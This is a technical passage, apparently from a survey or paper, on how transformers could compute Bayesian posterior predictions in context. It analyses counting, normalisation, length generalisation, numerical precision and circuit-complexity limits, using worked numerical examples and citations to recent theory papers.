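In the example with three hypotheses, the mean log-likelihoods after four examples are −0.655, −1.753 and −0.693. Their softmax gives weights of 0.436, 0.145 and 0.419, so the predicted probability of a 1 at A is 0.616 instead of 0.711. The second hypothesis gets a weight of 0.145, although its posterior probability is 0.007.

The error grows with more data. If the same four examples appear twice, the exact prediction rises to 0.730. With ten copies it is 0.829, and with a hundred it is 0.900. Repeating the examples doesn't change the means, so the pooled prediction stays at 0.616.

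With the log priors included, a softmax of the means gives hypothesis $k$ the weight

$$\frac{\pi_k L_k^{1/n}}{\sum_j \pi_j L_j^{1/n}}$$

This is a posterior whose likelihood has been raised to the power $1/n$, so the whole context counts as much as a single example. The evidence never accumulates, whereas under a fixed power $w$, as in Jewson's remedy for misspecified models, it accumulates more slowly than usual. If $h_1$ produces the data, the three mean log-likelihoods converge to −0.325, −2.083 and −0.693, and the pooled prediction at A converges to 0.678, although the true probability is 0.9.

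Extra layers don't help if they receive only proportions. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that a transformer with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask cannot count, because the strings 10 and 1100 get the same representation. A single token that doesn't repeat with the rest gets around this. The query can be that token. If it appears once after $n$ examples, its share of an even average over all the tokens is $1/(n+1)$, which changes when the number of examples doubles.

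### Where the count can come from

The most direct source of $n$ is the query's position. If one coordinate of the position embedding is the position number, the network can read $n$ from the query's vector. Such an embedding grows without limit, whereas the original sine and cosine embeddings are bounded and learned ones stop at some maximum position. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, use the coordinate $i/n$ at position $i$, which they call "admittedly not standard". That coordinate depends on the length of the whole string, which isn't available to an autoregressive network when it processes the first token.

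The other common source is a marked first token. A head that attends evenly to this token and the $n$ examples, with a value of 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere, returns $1/(n+1)$. If the log-likelihood coordinates are 0 at the marker, the same head also returns each model's total log-likelihood divided by $n+1$. Dividing this by $1/(n+1)$ gives the total. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses the same method to turn a count $C$ at position $i$ into $C/(i+1)$.

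The marker can also hold the prior. If its value for hypothesis $k$ is $\log \pi_k$, the head returns $s_k/(n+1)$, which is the whole score divided by a known number. A construction in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) similarly uses a first token to add pseudo-counts, which smooth the estimated frequencies much as a prior would.

Trained networks can also learn to get the count this way. In *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), small networks learned to count tokens. In one of them, the feed-forward layer's output depended on the beginning-of-sequence token's share of the attention average, and replacing the other token in the average with a different one did not change the output.

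### Multiplying by the count

Once the network has both $n$ and the mean, a feed-forward layer has to multiply them. The GeLU formula from the previous construction can do this over a limited range. Suppose the layer divides $n$ by 1,000 before applying the formula and multiplies the result by 1,000 afterwards. For small differences in mean log-likelihood, the layer then multiplies by 99.7 instead of 100 when $n$ is 100. At $n = 1{,}000$ the factor is 731, and at $n = 10{,}000$ it is 627. It never exceeds about 790. Beyond its range, the network therefore computes a posterior with the likelihood raised to a power below one, and the power keeps falling as the context grows. Using a constant larger than 1,000 extends the range, but the range is still limited.

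A network that starts from $1/n$ instead of $n$ must also invert it. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) proves that a feed-forward network with $\max(0,z)$ units needs a width proportional to $n$ to invert $1/x$ precisely enough to distinguish all counts up to $n$. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and Shrestha, 2026) instead examines how large the weights must be for a single softmax attention layer to give the exact count after rounding. Without normalisation, the largest parameter vector must grow in proportion to the maximum length $L$. With normalisation after the layer, it must grow as $L^{3/2}$, or as $L^{3/4}$ if the normalisation has a learned gain. With plain normalisation before the layer, weights of any size fail to give the exact count beyond some finite length.

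Bayesian prediction is easier than exact counting, because a small relative error in $n$ barely changes the prediction. If the network overestimates $n$ by 10%, all the total log-likelihoods grow by 10%, and the prediction in the example becomes 0.714 instead of 0.711. With two equally likely hypotheses, such an error never changes the posterior by more than about 0.02, at any context length, because the posterior is already close to 0 or 1 when the total log-likelihoods differ by a lot, and 10% of the difference is negligible when they differ by little. The lower bounds for exact counting therefore don't apply to this task.

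Linear attention without normalisation can return the total directly. With constant queries and keys, the head adds the values and doesn't divide by their number. This changes the architecture, since standard transformers use softmax attention. Replacing the softmax only works if the division is removed too. Bai and colleagues replace the softmax but still divide by the number of positions, so their heads also return means.

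### The missing factor in the regression theorem

This step is where the proof by Pathak and colleagues has its gap: the building block behind their scaled sum returns an average. With their weight of $-1/(2\sigma^2)$, the result is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2 n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\langle w_k, x_i \rangle - y_i\right)^2$$

This would be the correct exponent if the noise variance were $n\sigma^2$. To get the exponent in the theorem, the weight has to be $-n/(2\sigma^2)$.

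That makes the weights depend on the context length, so the proof as written gives a different network for each $n$. An autoregressive network that predicts after every example would also need a different factor at each position. In the three-hypothesis example, a network with the factor fixed at 4 is correct after four examples. After the first example, it predicts 0.865 instead of 0.713 because it counts that example four times. When the full context is given twice, it still predicts 0.711, while the exact answer is 0.730.

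The gap can be closed with a marked first token, which supplies $1/(n+1)$, and a division step, which the proof already uses for the softmax. One network can then work for a range of context lengths. Whether it can work for every length depends on how the division behaves when $1/(n+1)$ becomes very small.

### How much one example can change

Hahn (2020) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that, in a soft-attention transformer with fixed weights, changing one input token other than the last changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by the input length $n$.

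The proof first bounds the attention weights. If no dot product exceeds $A$ in absolute value, no position gets a weight above $e^{2A}/(n-1)$. A changed token can therefore affect any other position only by an amount of order $1/n$ in each layer. Feed-forward layers can enlarge the change by at most a constant factor, and with a fixed number of layers the product of these factors is also a constant. The argument assumes bounded embeddings and feed-forward functions that cannot turn a small change in input into an arbitrarily large change in output. An embedding that contains the position number itself is not bounded, so the argument does not cover it.

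Bayesian predictions have no such limit. In the three-hypothesis example, changing one output so that it no longer fits the pattern "A with 1, B with 0" divides the odds of $h_1$ against $h_3$ by 9. For every large $n$, there are contexts where these odds lie between 1 and 9 and $h_2$ has negligible probability. Making this change in such a context moves the exact prediction at A by at least 0.16. A network that meets Hahn's assumptions barely changes its prediction, so its error must be nearly 0.08 or more on at least one of the two contexts.

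This means a fixed-size network can't be accurate on every long context, but it can still be accurate on average. The odds of $h_1$ against $h_3$ are close to even only when about 73% of the examples fit the pattern. If one of the three hypotheses produced the data, that share tends to 90%, 10% or 50% as the context grows, so near-ties become exponentially rare. Hahn also points out that for any maximum length there can be a transformer that makes no mistakes on shorter contexts, if it gets more layers, more heads or larger weights as the maximum rises.

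The standard test case is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any bit changes the answer, so by Hahn's result the network's confidence must decrease on long strings. In response, Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer that answers correctly at every length. Its first layer computes the share of 1s and, from a marked token, the reciprocal of the length. For even lengths, the number that decides the answer shrinks as $1/n^2$ but always has the correct sign. In their tests, the transformer made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, although its log loss approached that of random guessing.

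They then restored the confidence with layer normalisation. If the deciding number is $s$, a layer that normalises the vector $(s, -s, 0, \ldots, 0)$ returns entries of the same size however small $s$ is. This works because exact normalisation can turn an arbitrarily small difference into a large one, which Hahn's proof doesn't allow. But Bayesian prediction depends on the size of $s$, and normalising in this way would give the leading hypothesis the same confidence after a narrow lead as after an overwhelming one.

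Dividing by the count puts the same property to better use. Suppose that each token holds a whole example and that a head returns the difference between every two scores, divided by $n+1$, together with $1/(n+1)$. A feed-forward layer can limit each difference to at most $20/(n+1)$ in size. It can do this exactly, because the limit is a multiple of a number it already has. Normalisation then divides by $1/(n+1)$ and restores the limited differences to full size. From these the network computes

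$$p(h_k \mid D) = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{s_j - s_k}}$$

where every exponent lies between −20 and 20, so a feed-forward network of fixed size can approximate the result. The limit costs almost nothing, because it only affects odds beyond 485 million to one. The network also has to clear the other coordinates at the query, or shrink them by the same factor, since normalisation acts on the whole vector. In exact arithmetic, one set of weights can therefore come within any chosen error of the Bayesian prediction at every context length.

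This fails in practice at very long contexts because implementations of layer normalization add a small constant $\varepsilon$, often $10^{-5}$, to the variance to avoid division by zero. Once the vector's variance is far below $\varepsilon$, the divisor is nearly constant, so the factor applied to the mean stops growing with the count. Chiang and Cholak note that Hahn's limit then applies again.

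They also tried to train transformers on parity and failed with every setting. Gradient descent would have trouble finding the correct solution because, near it, the loss oscillates rapidly as the weight that computes the share of 1s changes. The Bayesian score changes smoothly with the corresponding weight, so this failure is weak evidence about whether training can find the total log-likelihood.

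Another of their remedies, multiplying all the attention dot products by $\log n$, lets a head stay focused on one position as the context length $n$ grows. Without this factor, if a head gives one position a dot product of $c$ and all the others 0, that position's weight is $e^c/(e^c + n - 1)$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. With the factor and $c = 1$, the weight stays above one half. Chiang and Cholak trained networks on strings of length 10 to report the first symbol. At length 1,000, ordinary networks did hardly better than chance, while networks with the factor were perfect. A Bayesian construction can use the factor in the head that joins an input to its output, but it doesn't help the pooling head, whose dot products are all zero and so don't change.

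### Contexts longer than those in training

A network trained only on contexts of one length does not need to learn the number of observations, since a constant factor works just as well. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a network does with longer contexts. Their data are counts, each drawn from a Poisson distribution with its own unknown mean, and the means come from a common unknown distribution. The network has to estimate all the means at once. In the simplest experiments, the common distribution is one of 2, 5 or 10 fixed candidates with equal prior probability, which form a finite hypothesis class.

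The transformer has no positional encoding and no causal mask. Following *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2024), they describe it as one function of two things, the token at the current position and the proportions of the different values in the context. Suppose training at length $n$ makes this function exactly Bayesian. If a value $x$ makes up a share $\mu(x)$ of the context, the likelihood of hypothesis $k$ is

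$$\exp\left(n \sum_x \mu(x) \log h_k(x)\right)$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under that hypothesis. On a longer context of $n_{\text{test}}$ observations, the function receives new proportions but keeps the old factor $n$. The sum is then the total log-likelihood divided by $n_{\text{test}}$, so the network computes

$$p_\alpha(h_k \mid D) \propto \pi_k L_k^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n_{\text{test}}}$$

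Statisticians call this an $\alpha$-posterior or fractional posterior. Pure pooling is the case $n = 1$. The network with its factor fixed at 4 behaves in the same way, with $\alpha = 1/2$ on a context of eight examples.

Their theorem bounds the extra squared error compared with an estimator that knows the common distribution. For the ideal network, the bound stays of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, however long the test context is. With the exact posterior, it would keep shrinking as the test context grows, at order $1/n_{\text{test}}$. In their larger experiments, where training contexts had 512 observations, the error kept falling beyond that length but showed signs of levelling off.

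The experiments with finite classes test the mechanism more directly. Cannella and colleagues trained a transformer on the candidate distributions alone, ran it at several longer lengths, and measured its distance from $\alpha$-posterior estimates for a range of $\alpha$ values. With two candidates, the distance was smallest near $\alpha = n/n_{\text{test}}$ for every combination of lengths. The same held for 5 and 10 candidates, with larger error bars. This is good evidence that these trained networks use a fixed factor. It doesn't extend to language models, which can use their causal masks and position information to find the count.

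The effect of the fixed factor depends on how different the hypotheses are. In the three-hypothesis example, suppose $h_1$ produces unlimited data. A network with its factor fixed at 4 eventually predicts 0.825 at A instead of 0.9. With the factor fixed at 40, the odds of $h_1$ against $h_3$ settle at about 2.5 million to one, and the prediction is 0.9 to several decimal places. The error is serious only if the hypotheses are so similar that a context of the training length can't distinguish them, or if the data support them almost equally.

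### When normalisation helps

Dividing by the context length isn't always a mistake. For Gaussian process regression, Kang and colleagues found that networks with unnormalised attention fail outside their training range, while normalised ones remain stable. At each step of their iterative solver, the estimate $u(x)$ of the posterior mean at an input $x$ becomes

$$(1 - \eta\sigma^2)\,u(x) + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(x_i, x)\,\bigl(y_i - u(x_i)\bigr)$$

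where $\kappa$ measures the similarity of two inputs and $\eta$ is the step size. The sum grows with $n$, so the largest step size that still converges shrinks as $1/n$. A step size learned on short contexts is too large for long ones, and the estimates can diverge.

Normalised attention divides the sum by the total similarity $s_x = \sum_i \kappa(x_i, x)$, which makes the safe step size independent of $n$. The construction also divides the $\sigma^2$ term by $s_x$, so normalising changes the speed of the calculation but not its answer. Without this second division, the network would solve a different problem. If $s_x$ were about the same at every input, the answer would be the one for a noise variance $s_x$ times too large, and the posterior would again give the data too little weight.

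Kang and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on contexts of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on 40 to 200. Outside the training range, the error rose sharply for the unnormalised network but hardly changed for the normalised one. A normalised network still needs depth, because the equations become harder to solve as examples accumulate. Their theorem shows that, for a fixed accuracy, a number of layers proportional to $n$ is sufficient in one restricted construction, though their trained networks worked with far fewer. A finite class of stored hypotheses doesn't have this problem, because its scores are plain sums that need no iterative solution.

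They also tried a class of nine Gaussian processes, one for each combination of three length scales (how quickly the function varies) and three noise levels. The exact prediction is a mixture of nine Gaussians. They trained the networks on contexts of up to 256 examples. The table shows the share of outcomes that fell inside the networks' 90% prediction intervals, for this class and for a single Gaussian process.

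| Layers | One process, 256 examples | One process, 1,024 examples | Nine processes, 256 examples | Nine processes, 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.0% | 84.8% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| 16 | 90.1% | 87.7% | 89.7% | 88.7% |
| 32 | 90.5% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 90.2% |

The deepest networks still have nearly correct 90% intervals at four times the maximum training length. The 50% intervals for the nine-process class are too wide. With 32 layers, they contain about 59% of outcomes at 256 examples and 60% at 1,024. This error is already present within the training range, so the longer context isn't its main cause. Coverage also can't show whether the network weights the nine processes correctly, because a network that weights them incorrectly can still produce intervals of about the right width.

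## How large and how precise must the network be?

Pathak and colleagues' construction uses $2d + 4K + 2$ rows for $K$ linear rules on $d$-dimensional inputs, so a million rules on 20-dimensional inputs would need about four million rows. The weights would also have to store the 20 million numbers that define the rules. This storage is unavoidable if the rules have nothing in common, but the network often doesn't need to be that wide.

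### When a few numbers replace K scores

For linear rules, the summed squared error expands to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\langle w_k, x_i \rangle - y_i)^2 = w_k^\top \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big) w_k - 2\, w_k^\top \sum_i x_i y_i + \sum_i y_i^2$$

The last term is the same for every rule and cancels in the softmax. The other terms depend on the examples only through the entries of one symmetric matrix and one vector. For $d = 20$, that is 210 + 20 = 230 numbers, however large $K$ is. The network still has to turn these into $K$ scores. It can do this with the layout that has one token per hypothesis, where token $k$ combines $w_k$ with the 230 pooled numbers. A larger class then requires more tokens instead of more coordinates.

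Some classes don't need $K$ scores. Suppose there are 20 possible inputs, and each gives an output of 1 with probability either 0.9 or 0.1. Every combination is a hypothesis, so $K$ is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. If all combinations have equal prior probability, examples with one input give no evidence about the others. The prediction depends only on how many earlier examples share the query's input and how many of their outputs were 1. A head that attends to those examples, together with a count of them, replaces the million scores. Similarly, each token in the product sources of *Learning Source Structure* stands for a pair of symbols that follow independent Markov chains, so two 8 × 8 tables of counts replace one 64 × 64 table.

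Suppose the hidden rule is a permutation of ten symbols, so no two inputs share an output. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, such rules. If the examples contain no errors, the posterior is uniform over the permutations that agree with them. If the query's symbol has already appeared as an input, the network can look up its output. Otherwise, all unused outputs are equally likely, so after four different inputs each of the six remaining outputs has probability 1/6. The network needs a lookup head and a list of the outputs already used.

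Occasional errors in the outputs make this much harder. The evidence then forms a 10 × 10 table, whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the likelihood of all the examples with input $a$ if the rule maps $a$ to $b$. The likelihood of a permutation is a product of ten entries, one from each row and column. The sum of these products over all permutations is the table's permanent. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, list the permanent among the problems that transformers with realistic precision cannot solve exactly once the input is large enough, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The table's hundred entries summarise the context, but computing the prediction from them is hard.

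The hidden-encoding source in *Learning Source Structure* has the same difficulty. Sixteen labels stand for the pairs of a two-valued and an eight-valued symbol, and the assignment changes with every sequence. The exact predictor averages over 259,459,200 possible assignments, although a 16 × 16 table of transition counts contains nearly all the information it needs. A trained network with 25.8 million parameters, about a tenth of the number of assignments, came close to the exact predictions. The paper suggests that the network compares the rows of the count table, because labels that share a symbol have similar successors, but doesn't test this.

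### Hypotheses that are hard to evaluate

All of this assumes that the network can compute the probability each hypothesis assigns to an example. This assumption can fail even when $K = 2$. Suppose each input is a string, and the first hypothesis assigns output 1 a probability of 0.9 if the string belongs to some formal language and 0.1 otherwise. The second hypothesis swaps the two probabilities. The network needs only one score difference to compute the posterior, but to compute each term in that difference, it must decide whether a string belongs to the language.

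A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always decide whether a string belongs to a language. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point to regular and context-free languages that such transformers cannot recognise, but that transformers that repeat a block of layers can. If the strings have a maximum length, a table can store the answers, but for strings of 30 bits it has about a billion entries. A short list of hypotheses therefore guarantees a small network only if each hypothesis also takes little computation to evaluate.

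### How errors in the scores spread

Suppose that the network's score for hypothesis $k$ is off by $e_k$, and that no error exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. If $p_k$ is the exact posterior probability, the network computes

$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{e_k}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{e_j}}$$

The factor $e^{e_k}$ lies between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. The denominator is a weighted average of such factors, so it lies in the same range. Every posterior weight therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$ in either direction. The prediction is a sum of these weights times fixed probabilities, so it changes by at most the same factor, and the extra log loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ nats. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, no posterior weight or predicted probability changes by more than about 2%. An error that is the same for all hypotheses has no effect, because it cancels when the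 weights are normalized.

The accuracy an approximation needs depends on whether it comes before or after the sum over examples. If each log-likelihood is off by up to $\eta$, the total over $n$ examples can be off by $n\eta$. To keep the total within 0.01 over 1,000 examples, the network must compute each log-likelihood to within 0.00001. If a feed-forward layer approximates the logarithm with straight-line pieces, for probabilities between 0.1 and 1, this takes about 260 pieces, and the number grows with the square root of $n$. The logarithm before the final softmax comes after the sum, so it only needs to be accurate to within 0.01, which takes nine pieces.

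Errors in products also add up over the examples. In the regression construction, suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and one rule misses every output by exactly 0.1. After 1,000 examples, its summed squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$ should be 500, but the GeLU formula gives 494 because it returns squares about 1.2% too small. The relative error depends on the size of the residuals, so this 6-nat error doesn't cancel when the rules are compared. Dividing the residuals by ten first, as before, reduces it to about 0.06 nats. The later product of posterior weight and prediction doesn't need this scaling, because its error enters only once.

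The network also computes the exponentials after the sum. If it first subtracts the highest score, the largest exponential is 1, and an absolute error of $\tau$ in each exponential shifts at most about $K\tau$ of the posterior weight. A feed-forward layer therefore needs more accurate exponentials as the number of models $K$ grows. The attention softmax computes them directly, without this approximation.

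### Outcomes with probability zero

A network can't represent a log-probability of minus infinity for an outcome that a hypothesis rules out. If it uses −20 instead, other hypotheses can end up with larger penalties than the refuted one.

Suppose the first hypothesis is a deterministic rule, the second is a fair coin, and a context of 100 examples violates the rule once. The exact posterior probability of the rule is 0. In the network, however, the rule has a total log-likelihood of −20 and the coin has −69.3, so nearly all the weight goes to the rule, which the data have refuted. With one violation, the network wrongly ranks the rule above the coin from 29 examples onwards. In effect, the network has replaced the rule with a noisy version that errs about twice in a billion cases, and its answer would be correct if that version were the first hypothesis.

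Such contexts are very rare if one of the original hypotheses is true. The deterministic rule never produces a violation, and the probability that a fair coin violates the rule exactly once in 29 examples is about 5 in 100 million. Clipping therefore makes predictions only negligibly worse on average. But on data from outside the class, where rules with a few exceptions are common, the two predictors differ completely.

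A network can keep the probability of a refuted hypothesis near zero over a wide range of lengths by using an extra attention head for each hypothesis that an example could refute. The head's dot product is 20 for examples that violate the hypothesis and 0 for all others, and its value is 1 for violations and 0 otherwise. Even one violation among 1,000 examples then receives almost all the attention, so the head's output is close to 1, whereas it is 0 when there are no violations. A later layer can use this output to subtract a penalty proportional to $n$ that exceeds any loss a surviving hypothesis can have. If the data refute every hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives no prediction because it divides zero by zero, but any network still produces an output.

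### Rounding a mean

Computers store a number as a leading 1, a limited number of more binary digits (the mantissa bits) and an exponent. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) lists the standard formats. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has 7 mantissa bits. The other 16-bit format has 10, and the 32-bit format has 23.

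Between 0.5 and 1, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/256. Rounding can therefore change a mean log-likelihood near −0.69 by up to 1/512, or about 0.00195. When the network multiplies the mean by $n$, it also multiplies this error by $n$.

| Format | Largest error in the mean | Largest error in the total, 1,000 examples | Examples until the total can be off by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.00195 | 1.95 | 5 |
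| 16-bit, 10 mantissa bits | 0.00024 | 0.24 | 40 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000003 | 0.00003 | about 335,000 |

The bound on posterior weights implies that an error of 1.95 can change them by a factor of up to 50. In the example with inputs A and B, the fair coin $h_3$ has a mean of −0.6931, which bfloat16 rounds to −0.6914. If 732 of 1,000 examples fit the pattern "A with 1, B with 0", the mean for $h_1$ is −0.6942, which rounds to −0.6953. The exact odds are then 2.9 to 1 in favour of the coin, but the rounded means give 50 to 1. With 733 fitting examples, the exact odds are 3.1 to 1 in favour of $h_1$, but both means round to the same number, which makes the odds even.

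| Examples that fit the pattern | Exact prediction of 1 at A | With means in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 732 | 0.602 | 0.508 |
| 733 | 0.802 | 0.700 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the predictions agree with the exact ones to at least four decimal places.

An error of this size matters only near a tie, as in these contexts. If $h_1$ produces the data, it leads the coin by about 368 nats after 1,000 examples, and an error of 4 nats has no visible effect. Rounding is a serious problem when the hypotheses are very similar. Suppose two coins show heads with probability 0.5 and 0.53, and the second is the true one. The two mean log-likelihoods settle at −0.6931 and −0.6913, and bfloat16 rounds both to −0.6914. After 10,000 tosses the exact posterior odds are typically tens of millions to one, but the network's odds are even and stay even with more data.

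Subtracting the log-likelihoods before rounding solves this problem. Floating-point numbers have a roughly constant relative error, so a small number has a small absolute error. If the head averages the per-example difference between two log-likelihoods, the mean for 732 fitting examples is −0.00107, and bfloat16 stores it to within 0.4%. The total has the same relative error, as if the examples had been slightly miscounted. If the two hypotheses have equal prior probability, this error changes the posterior by less than 0.001 at any context length.

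This works only if the differences are accurate at each example. Under $h_1$ and $h_3$, a fitting example contributes log 1.8, or 0.5878, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.5859. Over 732 examples, the missing 0.0018 adds up to 1.35 nats, which removes most of the benefit. The network can store the rounding error in a second coordinate, pool the two coordinates separately and combine the results at the end. The method also assumes that the hardware computes the attention average at higher precision and rounds only the result. With more than two hypotheses, differences from a single reference aren't enough, because two hypotheses can be tied with each other but far from the reference. Pooling the difference for every pair avoids this problem, but it requires $K(K-1)/2$ differences for $K$ hypotheses, or 190 for a class of 20.

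If the network stores plain means instead, it needs an accuracy of $\varepsilon/n$, which takes about $\log_2(n/\varepsilon)$ bits. For 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 17 bits, and each doubling of the context adds one more. Theoretical work usually assumes precision proportional to $\log n$, which fits this requirement. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) notes that this much precision is enough to make a transformer's error shrink as a power of $1/n$.

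### What circuit complexity allows

Complexity theorists describe highly parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that operate on bits. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and gates that test whether enough of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow at most as a power of the input length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer whose numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits. Their circuits are uniform, which means that one simple algorithm generates the circuit for every input length.

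Bayesian prediction over a fixed class is within the uniform TC0 limit if the hypotheses' probabilities are fractions and each example is easy to evaluate. The calculation multiplies $n$ fractions for each hypothesis, adds the $K$ products and divides. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* cites a theorem that multiplying many numbers and dividing are both in uniform TC0. A circuit can therefore compute the exact likelihoods without taking logarithms.

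Merrill and Sabharwal's result is an upper bound, so it doesn't follow that a transformer can do everything in TC0. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that transformers with $\log n$ bits of precision recognise exactly the problems in TC0 if they have extra blank tokens after the prompt, as many as some power of its length. Some padded transformer can therefore determine the digits of the Bayesian prediction. The argument gives no useful estimate of the number of blank tokens, and it doesn't show that training would find the weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their impossibility results concern exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when the inputs are short.

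Constant precision is a more serious restriction. Svete and colleagues show that padded transformers with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits solve exactly the problems in AC0, the class of circuits without the counting gates. This holds even if the width grows as a power of the input length. AC0 doesn't contain majority, the problem of deciding whether more than half of the bits are 1. Chedid's two hypotheses about strings of As and Bs require that decision. The probability of another A is 0.68 when As lead by one and 0.32 when Bs do, so any network that predicts to within 0.1 on every string also solves majority. At fixed depth, therefore, the precision has to grow with the input length, even if the width grows too. The theorem also fixes the number of bits in intermediate sums, so it doesn't cover hardware that adds at higher precision.

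### Low precision with more layers

A network can also work at low precision if it has more layers. Brösamle and Eckstein construct standard softmax transformers that simulate any Turing machine by writing out intermediate steps. Width and depth grow with the logarithm of the maximum context length, while the number of mantissa bits stays constant. By their calculation, rounding to bfloat16 causes no failure until about $10^{38}$ tokens. In a network with the dimensions of GPT-3, the 96 layers limit the context to 65,536 tokens.

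The method keeps every coordinate of the residual stream at −1, 0 or 1, and writes positions in binary across several coordinates. Attention and rounding disturb these values slightly. After each attention step, a small feed-forward network resets any value within 0.25 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number, so errors never accumulate.

This protection doesn't directly apply to a mean log-likelihood, which takes more distinct values as the context grows, because the correcting network would have to grow with the number of values. A Bayesian predictor with this protection would have to store its counts in binary and add them in a tree, with roughly one level for each doubling of the context. Brösamle and Eckstein use such a tree to run finite automata. They don't construct a Bayesian predictor, but adding binary counts in the same way looks feasible.

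They also show that some earlier constructions tolerate rounding poorly. One encodes position $i$ by scaling the vector $(i, 1, -i, -1)$ to length one, and retrieves a position by finding the key with the largest dot product. In bfloat16, a search for position 7 returns position 6. The first error occurs at position 61 in 32-bit arithmetic and at 7,875 in 64-bit arithmetic. A Bayesian construction that used this encoding to match inputs with outputs in bfloat16 would mix up examples within a few tokens, long before the rounding of means became a problem.

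In their experiments, small transformers learned to imitate a Sudoku solver by writing out its steps. When training included solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, a six-layer network performed poorly on the longer ones, and switching its activations to 32 bits made no noticeable difference. An eight-layer network did well. Solving a Sudoku requires discrete steps and no averaging of evidence, so these results are only weak evidence about how much precision is needed to handle near-ties.

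### One network for every context length

Most of these results allow something to grow with $n$. In *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026) find that, under two conditions, one causal transformer with fixed weights can approximate a prediction rule at every length using only one attention layer and one feed-forward network.

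The first condition is that a longer sequence must sample the same stretch of time more finely, as when a sensor takes more readings per hour. Tokens close together in time can differ only by a limited amount, with the same limit for all sequences, and each token includes its relative position $i/n$. The second condition is that the prediction rules for different lengths approach a single continuous rule as the sampling becomes finer. For any chosen error level, the theorem then gives one set of weights that keeps the error below that level for all lengths, inputs and positions. Without the second condition, no transformer of this kind achieves this, whatever its depth.

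Independent examples in a prompt don't meet the first condition, because an A can follow a B at any sampling rate. Exact Bayesian prediction also fails the second, even on the smoothest possible inputs. Take two Gaussian hypotheses with variance 1 and means 1 and −1, equal priors, and a context in which all $n$ observations equal the same number $z$. The posterior probability of the first hypothesis is

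$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2nz}}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches a jump from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$, which is not continuous, so by the converse no stack of attention and ReLU layers with fixed weights stays close to the exact posterior at all lengths. This agrees with Hahn's limit on the influence of one token. This result does not apply to the construction that divides by $1/(n+1)$, because that construction uses exact layer normalisation, which this architecture lacks. A network that multiplies the mean by a constant factor computes a continuous rule, so for smooth inputs the theorem covers the fractional posterior but not the exact one.

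The guaranteed accuracy also improves very slowly with size. For a network with $p$ parameters, the error bound is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\log \log p}{\log p}\right)^{\beta/(d+2)}$$

where $d$ is the token dimension and $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the target. With $d = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, going from a million parameters to a trillion reduces the bound by only 11%. This is a guarantee for a very broad family of rules, so a particular rule may need far fewer parameters. A finite class with easy hypotheses has a direct construction and doesn't need the general theorem.

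Furuya and colleagues tested the input assumption on real data by measuring how fast the largest change between tokens shrinks as the tokens get closer together. The fitted exponent was between 0.04 and 0.39 for raw physical recordings, but only 0.011 to 0.013 for text embeddings, where neighbouring tokens differ almost as much as distant ones. The theorem therefore fits sensor data better than it fits language-model prompts.

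### Prediction with limited memory

Older work limits memory directly. A finite-state machine reads one observation at a time and moves among $S$ states, and its prediction depends only on the current state. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, survey what such machines can infer when the rules for changing state and for predicting stay fixed over time.

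A few states can be enough to distinguish two known hypotheses with a low error rate. Suppose a coin shows heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and a machine moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, stopping at the ends. In the long run, the machine is nine times as likely to be in any given state as in the next state toward the wrong end. If the number of states $S$ is even and the machine guesses the coin from the half it is in, it errs with probability $1/(9^{S/2} + 1)$. That is 1.2% with four states and about 0.002% with ten. Berg and colleagues attribute the best possible trade-off between error and number of states to Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover, who found that the error falls exponentially in the number of states. As the context grows, the error of the exact posterior tends to zero, but the error of a machine with fixed memory does not.

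This limit disappears if the rules can depend on a clock that counts the observations so far. Three states are then enough to make the error arbitrarily small. Storing a count of $n$ takes on the order of $\log n$ bits, so the survey includes the clock in the memory used. In a transformer, the query's position can supply the count.

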